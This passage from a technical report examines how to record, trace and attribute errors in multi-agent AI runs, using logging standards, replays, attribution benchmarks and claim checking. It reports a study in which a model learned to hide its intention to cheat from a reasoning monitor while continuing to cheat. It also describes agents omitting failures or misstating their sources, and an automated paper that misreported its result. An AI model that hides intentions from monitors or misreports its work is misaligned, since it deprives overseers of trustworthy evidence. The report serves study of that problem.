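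The word "lineage" doesn't appear in that text, but supervisors came to expect it. The *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asks for complete and up-to-date lineage for important risk figures, starting where the data first enters the bank. This lineage is often required for individual table columns. The ECB wants banks to be able to trace an error to its source quickly and check that data keeps its intended meaning as it moves between systems.

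Banks have been slow to adopt the Basel Committee's principles for aggregating risk data. An early assessment found one fully compliant bank, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*. The April 2020 progress report found none. The latest report, the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), found that two of 31 large banks fully complied as of June 2022, more than six years after the deadline. No principle was fully in place at all the banks.

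Full compliance is a strict test, and most banks' ratings were "largely compliant" or better. However, average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022. The Basel Committee suggests closer inspection may explain some of the changes. Banks also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did, and some considered themselves fully compliant while still working through years of data problems.

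Some of the obstacles were technical. Many banks relied on manual processes and old systems that didn't fit together. Several lacked complete lineage and a common set of definitions, which made it harder to find errors and make their systems consistent. Other problems came from management. Banks often gave the work too little money and attention, or underestimated how much one project depended on another.

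Relying on totals also caused problems. One bank collected mainly group-level totals until a crisis showed that it needed to know its exposure to individual counterparties. Some banks have since started to collect individual transactions from their subsidiaries so that they can recombine them to answer new questions. The planner in the van example made the same mistake as the first bank when it passed on only totals.

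BCBS 239 doesn't show what a strictly enforced law would achieve, because some countries never made the principles binding and supervisors mostly sent letters or ordered independent reviews. They very rarely used stronger measures, such as making a bank hold more capital. The ECB has since threatened to use such measures, and even to remove board members in severe cases. But in January 2026 the Basel Committee still described lineage as a challenging part of the principles, citing old systems, scattered data and lineage that keeps changing.

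Companies that sell AI agents have an advantage over banks because they can build recording into new systems from the start. But they often change their models, prompts and tools, so a record-keeping system that works one month may miss something the next. A regulator could check for such gaps with a fire drill, as some bank supervisors do when they require a bank to produce risk data in a simulated crisis. The regulator could ask an agent company to trace one figure from a six-month-old answer to its source within a day.

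## Which links can be recorded, and which must be inferred?

To trace a figure back through several agents, a company needs to know how the items in its log are related. Software can record some of these relations as they happen. Others depend on what a text means, or on what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to work them out afterwards.

### Logging every model call and tool call

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to cover AI agents, prompts, responses and calls to models. Its accompanying software fills in the record during a run and works with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

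1. When the program that offers the tools starts, the software creates an entry for the agent, with an identifier and a name.
2. The developer adds a decorator to each tool. This is a line of code that makes logging code run whenever the agent uses the tool. It stores the tool's inputs and outputs and links them to the agent.
3. The developer also puts a wrapper around the model, so that every prompt and response passes through the logging code. The wrapper stores both, along with the model's name, provider and settings.
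4. If a tool relied on a model's response, the software links the two with PROV's *wasInformedBy* relation.

A central service merges these entries with records from ordinary programs, so a single graph contains the agents' calls and the data they used.

In the van example, a decorator on the tool that opens web pages would log the address of the resale page and the text it returned. A wrapper around B's model would log the prompt containing this text, and then the finding of 24,000. But the prompt also contained the brief, the price page and the error message from the price guide. The wrapper stores all of it as one input, so the log can't show which part produced the 14,000.

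Souza and colleagues developed the system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer prints each layer. A physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layers, and another program scores them. An agent that calls GPT-4o then chooses a setting based partly on its earlier decisions, so a mistake on one layer can affect all the later ones. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran its example queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

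One of the five queries retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision on layer 2. Another traces a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to the results that depended on it. The evaluation shows that the graph can answer these queries, but it doesn't measure how often the answers are right or whether the graph is missing any calls.

Two of the queries also go beyond what logged calls can establish. For the reasoning behind a decision, the system returns the model's response, which is only what the model wrote about the decision. For a decision's influence on later steps, it follows the chain of inputs and outputs. That chain shows which later steps the decision reached, but not whether a different decision would have changed them.

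### Keeping a run together across agents

When agents run on different machines, their logs need a shared label. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to follow requests through their software, provides one. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and a trace identifier shared by every span in the run.

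Suppose the software gives the van question the trace identifier 7f3a (real ones are much longer). When the planner calls searcher B, the software attaches 7f3a and the identifier of the planner's current span to the request. B's software copies them into its own spans, including the one for the failed attempt to open the price guide. A developer who later searches for 7f3a finds every span from the run, arranged as a tree.

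The tree shows which operation started which. The planner started B's search and later called the calculator, so both appear as branches under the planner. No link between the branches shows that the subtraction used B's total. OpenTelemetry lets developers add such a link, but they have to write the code for it.

If another company runs searcher B, the trace can break where the request passes between the companies. The other company's software may ignore the identifier or replace it with a new one, which some firms do to protect their systems from outsiders. Even if it keeps the identifier, it normally sends its spans to its own database, so the planner's company sees only the request to B and the reply some minutes later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisations, identifies the splitting of necessary information among several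 agents' contexts as a basic obstacle to finding the cause of a failure. A contract could require the other company to keep the identifier and hand over its spans after a failure.

### What it takes to establish a link

The survey by Wang and colleagues classifies links by origin. A recorded link is one that software emits while the agents run. An inferred link is a judgment that a person or a model makes afterwards. A declared link is one that the agent itself asserts, for example by adding a citation. A fourth label covers links that software computes from the rest of the graph, such as the candidate links between sources and claims.

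Wang and colleagues also sort the relations themselves into four families, according to the evidence needed to establish them.

| Family | Question | Example from the van run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | What did a step use, produce or update? | The purchase search used the resale page | Read the log |
| Derivation | Is one text's content a transformation of another's? | The 14,000 in B's finding came from the resale page | Trace the content from one to the other |
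| Support | Does one text justify, contradict or invalidate another? | The resale page supports a resale value of 14,000 | Read both texts |
| Causal dependence | Would a step have gone differently without something else? | B used the old page because the price guide failed to load | Change the suspected cause and run the step again |

Whether a link can be recorded or must be inferred depends partly on how developers build the system. If B's model decides to try another page after an error, the causal link must be inferred. If a fixed rule in the software starts a new search after every error, the software can log the cause. Similarly, if the planner refers to B's finding by its identifier instead of retyping the number, the software can record where the calculator's input came from.

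Reading two texts isn't always enough to judge whether one supports the other. A current price guide that lists 11,000 contradicts the resale page, but a reader can't decide whether the guide invalidates the page's figure without knowing which source is newer and which has more authority.

A log can show which page an agent opened, provided that nobody has altered the log, but careful readers may disagree about what the page supports. Wang and colleagues therefore object to reporting a single accuracy figure for a whole provenance graph. A company could avoid mixing the two kinds of link by labelling each one as recorded or inferred.

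### Replaying a run to test a cause

The log of the van run contains B's message with the total of 24,000, followed by the planner's call to the calculator with the same number. This is good evidence that B's figure reached the calculator, but it doesn't prove that B's error changed the answer.

To test that, a developer can restore the run to the moment when B reported its finding, replace 14,000 with 11,000 and the total with 27,000, and rerun the remaining steps. The calculator will show that leasing is 1,800 euros cheaper. The planner and the writer are language models whose outputs may vary, so the developer should repeat the run with each figure. If the writer recommends buying in all 20 runs with the old figure and leasing in 19 of 20 with the new one, B's error almost certainly changed the answer.

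This test doesn't show why B used the outdated page. To find out, the developer would have to rerun B's search from the start and let the price guide load normally. Testing whether the planner's brief was at fault would take another set of runs with a better brief.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should rerun the agent with that thing changed, or use a method that others have validated with such reruns. Many published explanations come from a person or a model reading the finished log. A reader can notice that an error message came before a bad answer, but can't tell from the log alone whether the answer would have been better without it.

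A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

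The final scores were the same in all the runs, so anyone who checked only the results would have missed the problem. The researchers used a fixed script instead of a language model agent, so the experiment shows that a restored run can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause, but not how much such differences matter to a real agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first replaying the run unchanged and measuring how well it matches the original. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model, and the developer then has to compare the results of many runs.

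Replays can also go wrong if an agent has already acted on the error. Suppose an agent ordered the van before anyone noticed the mistake. If the developer corrected the figure in the log but left the order in place, the replay would test a situation that could never have arisen, in which the agent had the right figure and still bought the van.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

Running many replays for every failure takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tested whether models can find the fault by reading the log. The models usually look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The common starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs. In the original study, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best score for identifying the exact step was only 14.2%.

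In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replays to produce training data for this task. For each failed run, a model that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction to one step at a time, starting with the first, and the software reran the later steps until a correction led to success. The team also corrupted single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples. On Who&When, without seeing the correct answers, the trained model identified the right agent in about 64% of cases. It found the exact step in 20.7% of runs by hand-built teams of agents and 37.3% of runs by automatically generated teams. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, did slightly better on the automatically generated teams, finding the step in 38.8% of runs.

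One of their cases resembles the van example. A team of agents named the wrong sales region because its web agent had opened a file with the wrong date at step 2. A small model without the special training blamed a coding error at step 6, while the trained model traced the mistake to the file.

*Aegis* (2025) describes a larger collection of 9,533 failures, which the researchers created by tampering with agents' inputs or outputs in successful runs. Models had to name the faulty agents and the type of error each one made. The study graded them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses faults or reports false ones. The best model overall scored 76.5 for naming agents on the study's own test set and 51.1 on Who&When. For naming both the agent and the type of error, it scored 16.6 and 4.0. Models can therefore often tell which agent failed but not what it did wrong.

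Newer results vary widely with the kind of failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the log to a separate open model and trains a classifier on that model's internal activity, instead of prompting the model for a verdict. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the 2025 benchmark, replays a successful run up to a certain point and then inserts an error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 long runs that failed without an inserted error. The table gives the share of runs in which each study's best method found the exact step.

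| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Average steps per run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | Ordinary runs | 22 (whole benchmark) | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Ordinary runs | 22 (whole benchmark) | 33.3% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | One inserted error | 7.5 | 91.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | Ordinary runs | 156 | 24.1% |

The 91.4% comes from short runs, and Jin and colleagues trained their classifier on other examples from the same benchmark. A random choice of step was right 25.7% of the time in those runs, compared with about 6% for the hand-built teams in Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the faults in them. Finding the origin of an ordinary failure in a long log therefore remains an open problem, even though finding an artificial error in a short one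 is nearly solved.

In LongRCA Bench, half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the hotel cost. The best method identified the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, while always choosing the role most often responsible in each type of task would have been right in 40.3%. These results all used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model may do better.

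People also find the task hard. When two of the study's annotators examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same role 66.1% of the time. In 38.1% of these comparisons, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the disagreements to produce the final labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one. The annotators' disagreements support the first claim. But the annotators still agreed with one another more often than the best method agreed with the final labels, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the low scores.

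Some of the disagreement concerns rules for assigning blame. In LongRCA Bench, the fault lies with an instruction if it already contains the error and another agent carries it out. If the planner's brief had told B to find a resale value without asking for a current one, annotators could reasonably have disagreed about whether the brief contained the error or B introduced it.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. If one searcher reported a price 2,000 euros too low and another reported a resale value 2,000 euros too high, buying would seem to cost 23,000 euros instead of 27,000. Correcting either error alone would raise the cost to 25,000, still below the 25,200 for leasing, so the advice would still be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "diffuse causation" and says that only the participating agents as a group can be held responsible for the result. By contrast,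 it regards uncertainty about which step was decisive as a problem that better record-keeping can solve. The LongRCA results make that doubtful, because the annotators disagreed even with the complete logs.

Models that read logs may be more useful for shortlisting the steps that could have caused a failure than for identifying a single one. On one set of ordinary failures, Jin and colleagues' classifier ranked the faulty step first in 35.7% of runs and among the top five in 78.0%. A developer could then replay those five steps with corrections instead of testing every step in the run.

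### An agent's own account

Asking searcher B where it got the resale value would take even less work. Suppose B answers that it used the current price guide. The log shows that this is false, because the guide failed to load. But if both pages had loaded, the log would show only that B's model had received both, not which one B relied on.

Wang and colleagues classify written reasoning as a declared link for the same reason. A model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates the answer, and doesn't observe the computation behind that answer. It may cite a passage it didn't use, or rely on one it never mentions. Even if the explanation is convincing, a developer needs other evidence that it is true.

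Training can make this problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved. The experiment shows that a company can make its agents' explanations look better while making them less useful as evidence, but it covered only coding tasks and doesn't show how often written reasoning is misleading in general. The researchers recommend against applying strong training pressure to written reasoning.

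Agents may also leave out problems they ran into. In the van example, B didn't say in its finding that the price guide failed to load. An automatic log of tool calls would still include the failed request.

An agent asked to check its own work may also fail to correct its errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers gave models identical wrong claims under different labels. The models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it was labelled as their own earlier thinking. The experiment used single claims in mathematics and logic, so the effect may differ in longer tasks. The results suggest that B is a poor choice to review B's own finding, and that a replay should keep each message's label the same unless the developer is testing the label's effect.

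### Agents that exchange internal states

The agents discussed so far communicate in text. A language model computes each new word from long lists of numbers called hidden states. If two agents use compatible models, one can pass these numbers directly to the other, which saves the time of writing and reading a message. Researchers have built experimental systems that do this.

Software could still log that B sent a block of numbers to the planner, and keep a copy. A developer could replay the run with a different block to see whether the answer changed. But nobody could read the block to find out whether it contained the figure of 14,000 or a warning that the page was old. Links of support and derivation would be very hard to establish, because they depend on comparing the contents of two items.

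Jin and colleagues' results show that a classifier can extract some information from hidden states. However, it was trained on examples in which the faulty step was already known, and its scores for each step don't show what the numbers mean. A company could require B to write a summary alongside the numbers, but the summary would be another declared account, and the planner might act on something in the numbers that the summary left out.

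## How detailed should the record be?

A company that can log everything agents write to each other still has to choose the record's granularity, which is the size of the smallest thing it tracks. Wang and colleagues distinguish six levels: run, step, tool call, parameter, claim, and word or span. The first four divide up the agents' work and the last two divide up the text, so a company can record the work in great detail and the text hardly at all, or the reverse.

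### From the whole run to single words

A run-level record stores the question, the answer, the time, and the agents and models that took part. For the van answer, it would name the planner, searchers A and B, the calculator and the writer. An auditor could use it to find every run that involved a faulty model, but not to learn which agent did what.

A step-level record adds each agent's task, inputs and output. A developer can see that B supplied the resale value of 14,000 euros and that the planner passed on only totals. The record doesn't show where B got the value unless B mentioned it.

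At the tool-call level, the record also contains every search, page request and calculation, with its result. It shows that the price guide failed to load and that B then opened the resale page. It can't show which text in B's context window the 14,000 came from.

A parameter-level record tracks the origin of each value that an agent passes to a tool. The calculator's 25,200 came from A's finding and its 24,000 from B's. This detail matters most when a tool acts on the world. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then emails a dealer. A list of tool calls includes both events, but doesn't show whether the dealer's address came from the user or from the page, where an attacker could have planted it. Software that tracks the address's origin can stop the email before it is sent, though it can't tell whether a value from a trusted source is correct.

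A claim-level record breaks the answer into statements and links each one to its evidence. "Buying saves 1,200 euros" depends on the cost of buying, which depends on the resale value, which depends on the outdated page. A user needs this level of detail to trace the sentence to the page that made it wrong. But the record leaves out the failed price guide because it supports no claim, so a developer still needs the tool calls to learn why B used that page.

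Word-level or span-level records can link "14,000" to its exact place on the page, or identify who wrote each phrase. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a watermark with a separate key for each agent, which can reveal authorship after the logs are gone. An auditor with the keys scores the text against each agent's pattern, averages the scores over a moving window, and marks a boundary where a different agent begins to fit best. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), this method attributed about 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly in teams of four to six agents. With all identity information removed, its agent-level attribution was about 22 to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. For the van answer, even a perfect record of authorship would identify only the writer, which made no mistake.

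Wang and colleagues would log each step and spend the remaining budget on replaying runs and having people judge the evidence, rather than log as finely as the budget allows. Even a log of every token would leave support and causal links to be inferred. Finer records also take more storage and expose more private data.

The table gives the coarsest level that can serve each purpose.

| Purpose | Coarsest level | What else it takes |
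|---|---|---|
| Naming who took part | Run | Exact model versions |
| Debugging: which agent introduced the error? | Step | A replay to confirm the cause |
| Debugging: why did B use an old page? | Tool call | Failed calls as well as successful ones |
| Blocking an unsafe action | Parameter | A check before the tool runs |
| Checking a fact | Claim | The text of the source as the agent read it |
| Settling liability | Step | Replays, and the duties that each company had accepted |
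| Finding who wrote a passage after the logs are lost | Span | Keys that were in use when the agents wrote |

To decide liability, the record only needs to cover each step. The dispute is usually about what would have happened if one party had acted differently, and answering that requires replaying the steps with that party's action changed, rather than logging more detail.

### What a merger does to the findings

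The writer agent condenses, paraphrases and reconciles what the other agents found, so it is hard to tell where a sentence came from. The sentence "Buying saves 1,200 euros" has at least five contributors. A and B found the costs, the planner chose to pass on totals, the calculator subtracted them and the writer chose the words. A record that allows only one author per sentence leaves out four of these contributors.

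Merging can also produce a statement that no source supports. Suppose a third searcher had found that the current resale value was 11,000 euros, and the writer had averaged this with the other finding and used 12,500. Buying would then cost 25,500 euros, 300 more than leasing, so the advice would change to leasing. The 12,500 derives from both findings, but neither page supports it.

If the writer had instead rejected the 11,000 and kept the 14,000, the answer would look the same as in the original run. The rejected finding would be the most useful item in the record. Wang and colleagues call evidence "omitted" if it was available during the run but supports no claim in the answer. That definition also covers every irrelevant page, such as the customer reviews that B opened and ignored. The 11,000 stands out only if someone marks it as contradicting a claim in the answer.

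Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe a case in which a report hid a result of this kind. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its experiments raised accuracy but also increased the computation. The finished paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. A list of supporting evidence would not have revealed the problem, because the paper did include the accuracy figures. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how openly a report shows conflicting evidence, as well as how many claims have sources, whether the sources support them and how much work it takes to check them.

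To find out how often merging causes errors, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source research systems. They took sentences from final reports whose citations were missing or inadequate, and compared each sentence with the inputs of the agent that wrote it:

1. A judge model looks for passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the agent made something up.
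2. The software sets aside passages without citations. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on unsourced material.
3. The software keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites. If these are not enough, the sentence's own citations are missing or incomplete.
4. If the sentence passes every test, the software moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and starts again. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original page.

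In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the lead agent, compared with 52.6% and 100% in the other two systems. AI-Q's lead agent made mistakes less often than the subagents that wrote research notes (in 30.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 70.8%), but many of the subagents' sentences never reached a report. About 70% of the lead agent's errors involved citations. Its inputs supported these sentences, but it used unsourced material or failed to carry the sources over.

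Combining documents seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When AI-Q summarized all the pages from a search together, 62% of the sampled sentences had errors. In the other two systems, summaries of one page at a time had errors in 0.9% and 14.9% of sampled sentences. The systems used different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap. The percentages are approximate, since the automatic method for checking sentences agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

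Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's lead agent excerpts from the original pages in place of the subagents' notes. The share of claims supported by their cited sources rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information worked equally well. The standard errors were between three and four percentage points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

Merging can also lose an agent's doubts about a source. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of web pages that all repeated an invented claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak origin in 97 of 100 cases. But when it answered only from its own summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100. Adding GPT-4o's own label for the source to the summary reduced this to 3.

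The researchers also tried labels written by a stronger model. With correct labels, four older OpenAI models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. When a label wrongly described a weak source as independent evidence, the models accepted the claim in 159 of 164 cases. Models therefore reliably adopt the judgment in a label, whether it is right or wrong. Each summary covered a single claim, so labels may work less well in a long report.

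In the van example, B could have returned the 14,000 with its source, the page's date and a note that the preferred guide had failed. If the software had kept these fields attached to the number, the planner could have shortened the text without losing the warning.

### Splitting text into claims and matching them to evidence

Many systems build the claim-level record after the answer is finished. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one model lists the factual claims in a report with the web addresses cited for each. Another model compares each claim with its source and labels it supported, insufficient or contradictory. A source that contains only a "page not found" message counts as insufficient. *PaperTrail* (2026) also splits the sources into claims, so it can show readers what the answer left out. In a study with 26 researchers, it lowered their trust in the answers.

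*TRACER* (2026) has the agent write the links along with the answer. For every sentence, the agent must name a tool output, copy a passage from it exactly, and state how it used the passage, for example by compression or inference. Software can check that the passage appears in the tool output, but not that it justifies the sentence. In the van run, the writer received only the calculator's difference, so its link would end there. The planner and searcher B would have to provide their own links for a reader to trace the difference back to the resale page.

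If an answer is split into claims that are too small, they lose their context. For example, "The van will be worth 14,000 euros after five years" might be shortened to "The van will be worth 14,000 euros", which a page about three-year-old vans would seem to support. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking the parts of a claim and then comparing the evidence with the full claim.

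If the claims are too large, the checker may overlook a part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. For example, a checker might accept "the van costs 38,000 euros and resells for 14,000" after reading only the price page. A strict checker, however, can reject an otherwise correct claim because of one wrong detail, such as a year, as *TriQua* (2026) points out. *TriQua* stores a basic fact and attaches details such as dates separately, so that a checker can reject the date and keep the fact.

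The splitter may also correct a mistake while rewriting a sentence, and the checker then approves a claim that isn't in the answer. To avoid this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the splitter to copy claims word for word.

Splitters can still be accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers, in which only one claim misrepresented the answer and another 13 couldn't be understood out of context. But accurate splitting doesn't guarantee better checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that claim size affects the verdicts and that splitting doesn't help all checkers consistently. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that splitting helps only if the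 checker has evidence and reliable labels for each part, and can otherwise make the results worse.

Matching claims to evidence causes its own errors. A sentence on a page may support a claim that the next paragraph undermines. The resale page might give a figure of 14,000 euros and then add that it applies only to low-mileage vans. A checker that reads only the matching sentence will approve the claim.

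Pages that copied a figure from one another add no new support, but a claim-level record would show a separate link for each one. Jiao and colleagues tested twelve models on pairs of page sets that differed only in whether the pages traced back to one origin or two. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively. A record therefore needs to link sources to each other as well as to claims, but the links between sources are hard to recover if the pages don't cite one another.

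### Agent Trace, a format for code

Programmers have a simpler version of the problem because they already track text line by line. Version control systems such as Git store each revision of a program, and the command "git blame" shows who last changed a line, but not whether that person or an AI agent wrote it. *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification that the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January, defines a format for recording this.

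Every record must have a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files. It can also name the editing tool and the revision of the program. For each file, the record lists the conversations with an AI system that contributed to it. Each conversation entry must list the ranges of lines the conversation produced, such as lines 10 to 25, and can include a link to the conversation. The contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown, and an AI contributor can have a model name. If another agent took over partway through, a range can have a different contributor from the rest of the conversation.

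Line numbers change as people edit a file, so each range refers to the file as it was at the recorded revision. To learn who wrote a line, a developer uses "git blame" to find the revision that last changed it, then looks up that revision's record. A range can also include a content hash, a checksum of its text. Software can use the hash to recognise lines that someone has moved unchanged, but even a small edit produces a different hash.

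Cursor excludes legal ownership, training data and code quality from the specification. It also leaves storage to developers and doesn't settle what should happen to the records when developers merge or rearrange revisions. The format gives more detail about the text than about the work behind it. It can show that a model wrote line 12, but the reason for the line is at best in the linked conversation. Each range also has only one contributor and room for one model name. If one agent planned a function, another wrote it and a third corrected it, the label "AI" is accurate but not very informative.

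Even the line numbers can be wrong. Cursor published sample software with the specification, and *fix(reference): Fix line attribution accuracy and add Claude Code model extraction* (muraalee, 2026) reports an error in how it handled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Claude Code edits a file, it sends the old and new text with some unchanged lines around them. The sample software credited all of this text to the AI, so it recorded lines 1 to 3 after an edit that added only line 2. It also left out the model's name, which Claude Code stores in a separate transcript. The proposed correction, still awaiting approval in March 2026, credits only the lines that differ between the old and new text.

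Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as backers of the specification. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams that use coding agents to assess tools that are based on it, and mentioned support from Cline and OpenCode. Thoughtworks also named Git AI, which tracks AI-written lines automatically and lists twelve supported coding agents. But in November 2026, the specification was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments.

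### Why there is often no single correct graph

Researchers would ideally measure the accuracy of a provenance record by comparing it with a correct one. But two careful developers could draw different graphs of the van run and both be right. One might show the purchase search as a single step and the other as five. They might disagree about whether B's finding depends on the price page if B had already seen the same price elsewhere. One might say that the failed price guide caused B to open the resale page, and the other that B had planned to open both.

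Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to score a record despite such disagreements:

- Define a set of acceptable graphs and accept any record that matches one of them.
- Score each link separately, and give more weight to links that more annotators included.
- Compare the record with the smallest graph that explains the result, using replays to test whether each link is necessary.

The last option discards information. If two pages each gave the correct price, the smallest graph would include only one of them. Whichever method researchers choose, they need to report how often the annotators agreed, because that limits how high a meaningful score can be.

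Another difficulty in measuring whether a record is complete is that nobody can count events the software failed to log. Wang and colleagues propose using a test system that logs everything and checking how much of that log another recorder captures. They found no agreed definition of completeness or accuracy for agent provenance in the work they surveyed.

They also catalogued 25 benchmarks, none of which tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, any actions and the repair of errors. Citation benchmarks label whether a source supports a claim, benchmarks for failed runs label the step responsible, and some security benchmarks label the influence of untrusted text. None measures whether a system used the record to repair a mistake. The catalogue isn't exhaustive, and Hirsch and colleagues have since traced report errors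 back through several agents, but their work doesn't cover memory, actions or repairs.

Until such a benchmark exists, a company can test its records with questions that have known answers, as the Provenance Challenges did. It could plant an outdated resale page in a test run, then ask a developer who didn't plant it to trace the final answer back to the page and the agent that used it, and to find every other answer the page affected.

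## What does the record cost to store?

To trace an error back through a run, a developer needs the text that the agents read and wrote. One run produces fairly little text, but much agent software saves the same text many times.

### Why records grow with the square of a run's length

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the software sends it the whole conversation each time. In the van example, searcher B's first prompt contains only the brief. The second adds the error message from the price guide, the third adds the price page, and the fourth adds the resale page. Software that saves every prompt in full stores the brief four times.

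Suppose each of T steps adds m bytes, and the software saves the whole history at every step. The first save takes m bytes, the second 2m and the last Tm, so the total is:

m + 2m + … + Tm = mT(T + 1)/2

Doubling the length of a run therefore makes the record about four times as large. An agent that reads a 2 KB file 200 times takes in only 400 KB of text, but the saved histories add up to 2 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 40,200 KB, or about 40 MB.

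The growth slows once the history fills the model's context window. Robert (2026), in *How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x*, estimates that a single prompt rarely exceeds 3.2 MB, because many agents shorten their history when a window of a million tokens is about 80% full. Each later call therefore rarely adds more than that to the record. Laminar sells software for recording agent runs.

### How much agents leave on disk

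*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFootprint, a benchmark that measures the files an agent leaves behind. The researchers tested eight frameworks (software libraries for building agents) in the configurations that each framework's documentation describes for saving sessions. They did 1,061 runs, including repeats with other models, each in its own sandbox, and compared the files there before and after each run.

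In one task, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. Using the LangGraph framework, it stored an average of 323 MB, about eight times the 40 MB that the formula gives.

Much of the difference probably comes from how often LangGraph saves. According to *Checkpointers*, documentation from LangGraph's developer, LangChain, the framework saves a full snapshot, or checkpoint, after every step, plus two at the start of a run. A round in which the model asks for the file, a tool reads it, and the model answers therefore produces five snapshots. With five snapshots per round, the formula gives about 200 MB. The formula also leaves out the questions, the model's replies, the formatting, and the separate copy of each step's output that LangGraph stores.

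The formula doesn't predict the growth exactly either. After 100 rounds, LangGraph had stored 153 MB, 15 times the formula's figure, but the total then grew more slowly. Yu and colleagues suspect that LangGraph consolidated some of the checkpoints.

Other frameworks used much less storage. AutoGen, which also saves the full history repeatedly, used 102 MB, while three frameworks that limit the history they send or store used between 1.4 and 36.4 MB.

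LangGraph can also save only what changed. In LangChain's own test on a simulated coding session of 200 turns, this reduced the saved data from 5.3 GB to 129 MB (Runkle, 2026, *Delta Channels*). The software still saves a full snapshot every 50 steps. To restore the session at a given step, it loads the last snapshot before that step and applies the changes between the two. Less frequent snapshots would take less space but make restoring slower.

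### Why size doesn't show whether a record is useful

In AgentFootprint's main test, agents answered five questions about ten documents of about 60 KB each. The five frameworks that left records and answered every question correctly stored between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task, a 15.7-fold spread. SmolAgents also answered every question correctly but left nothing on disk, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal that its runs are impossible to investigate.

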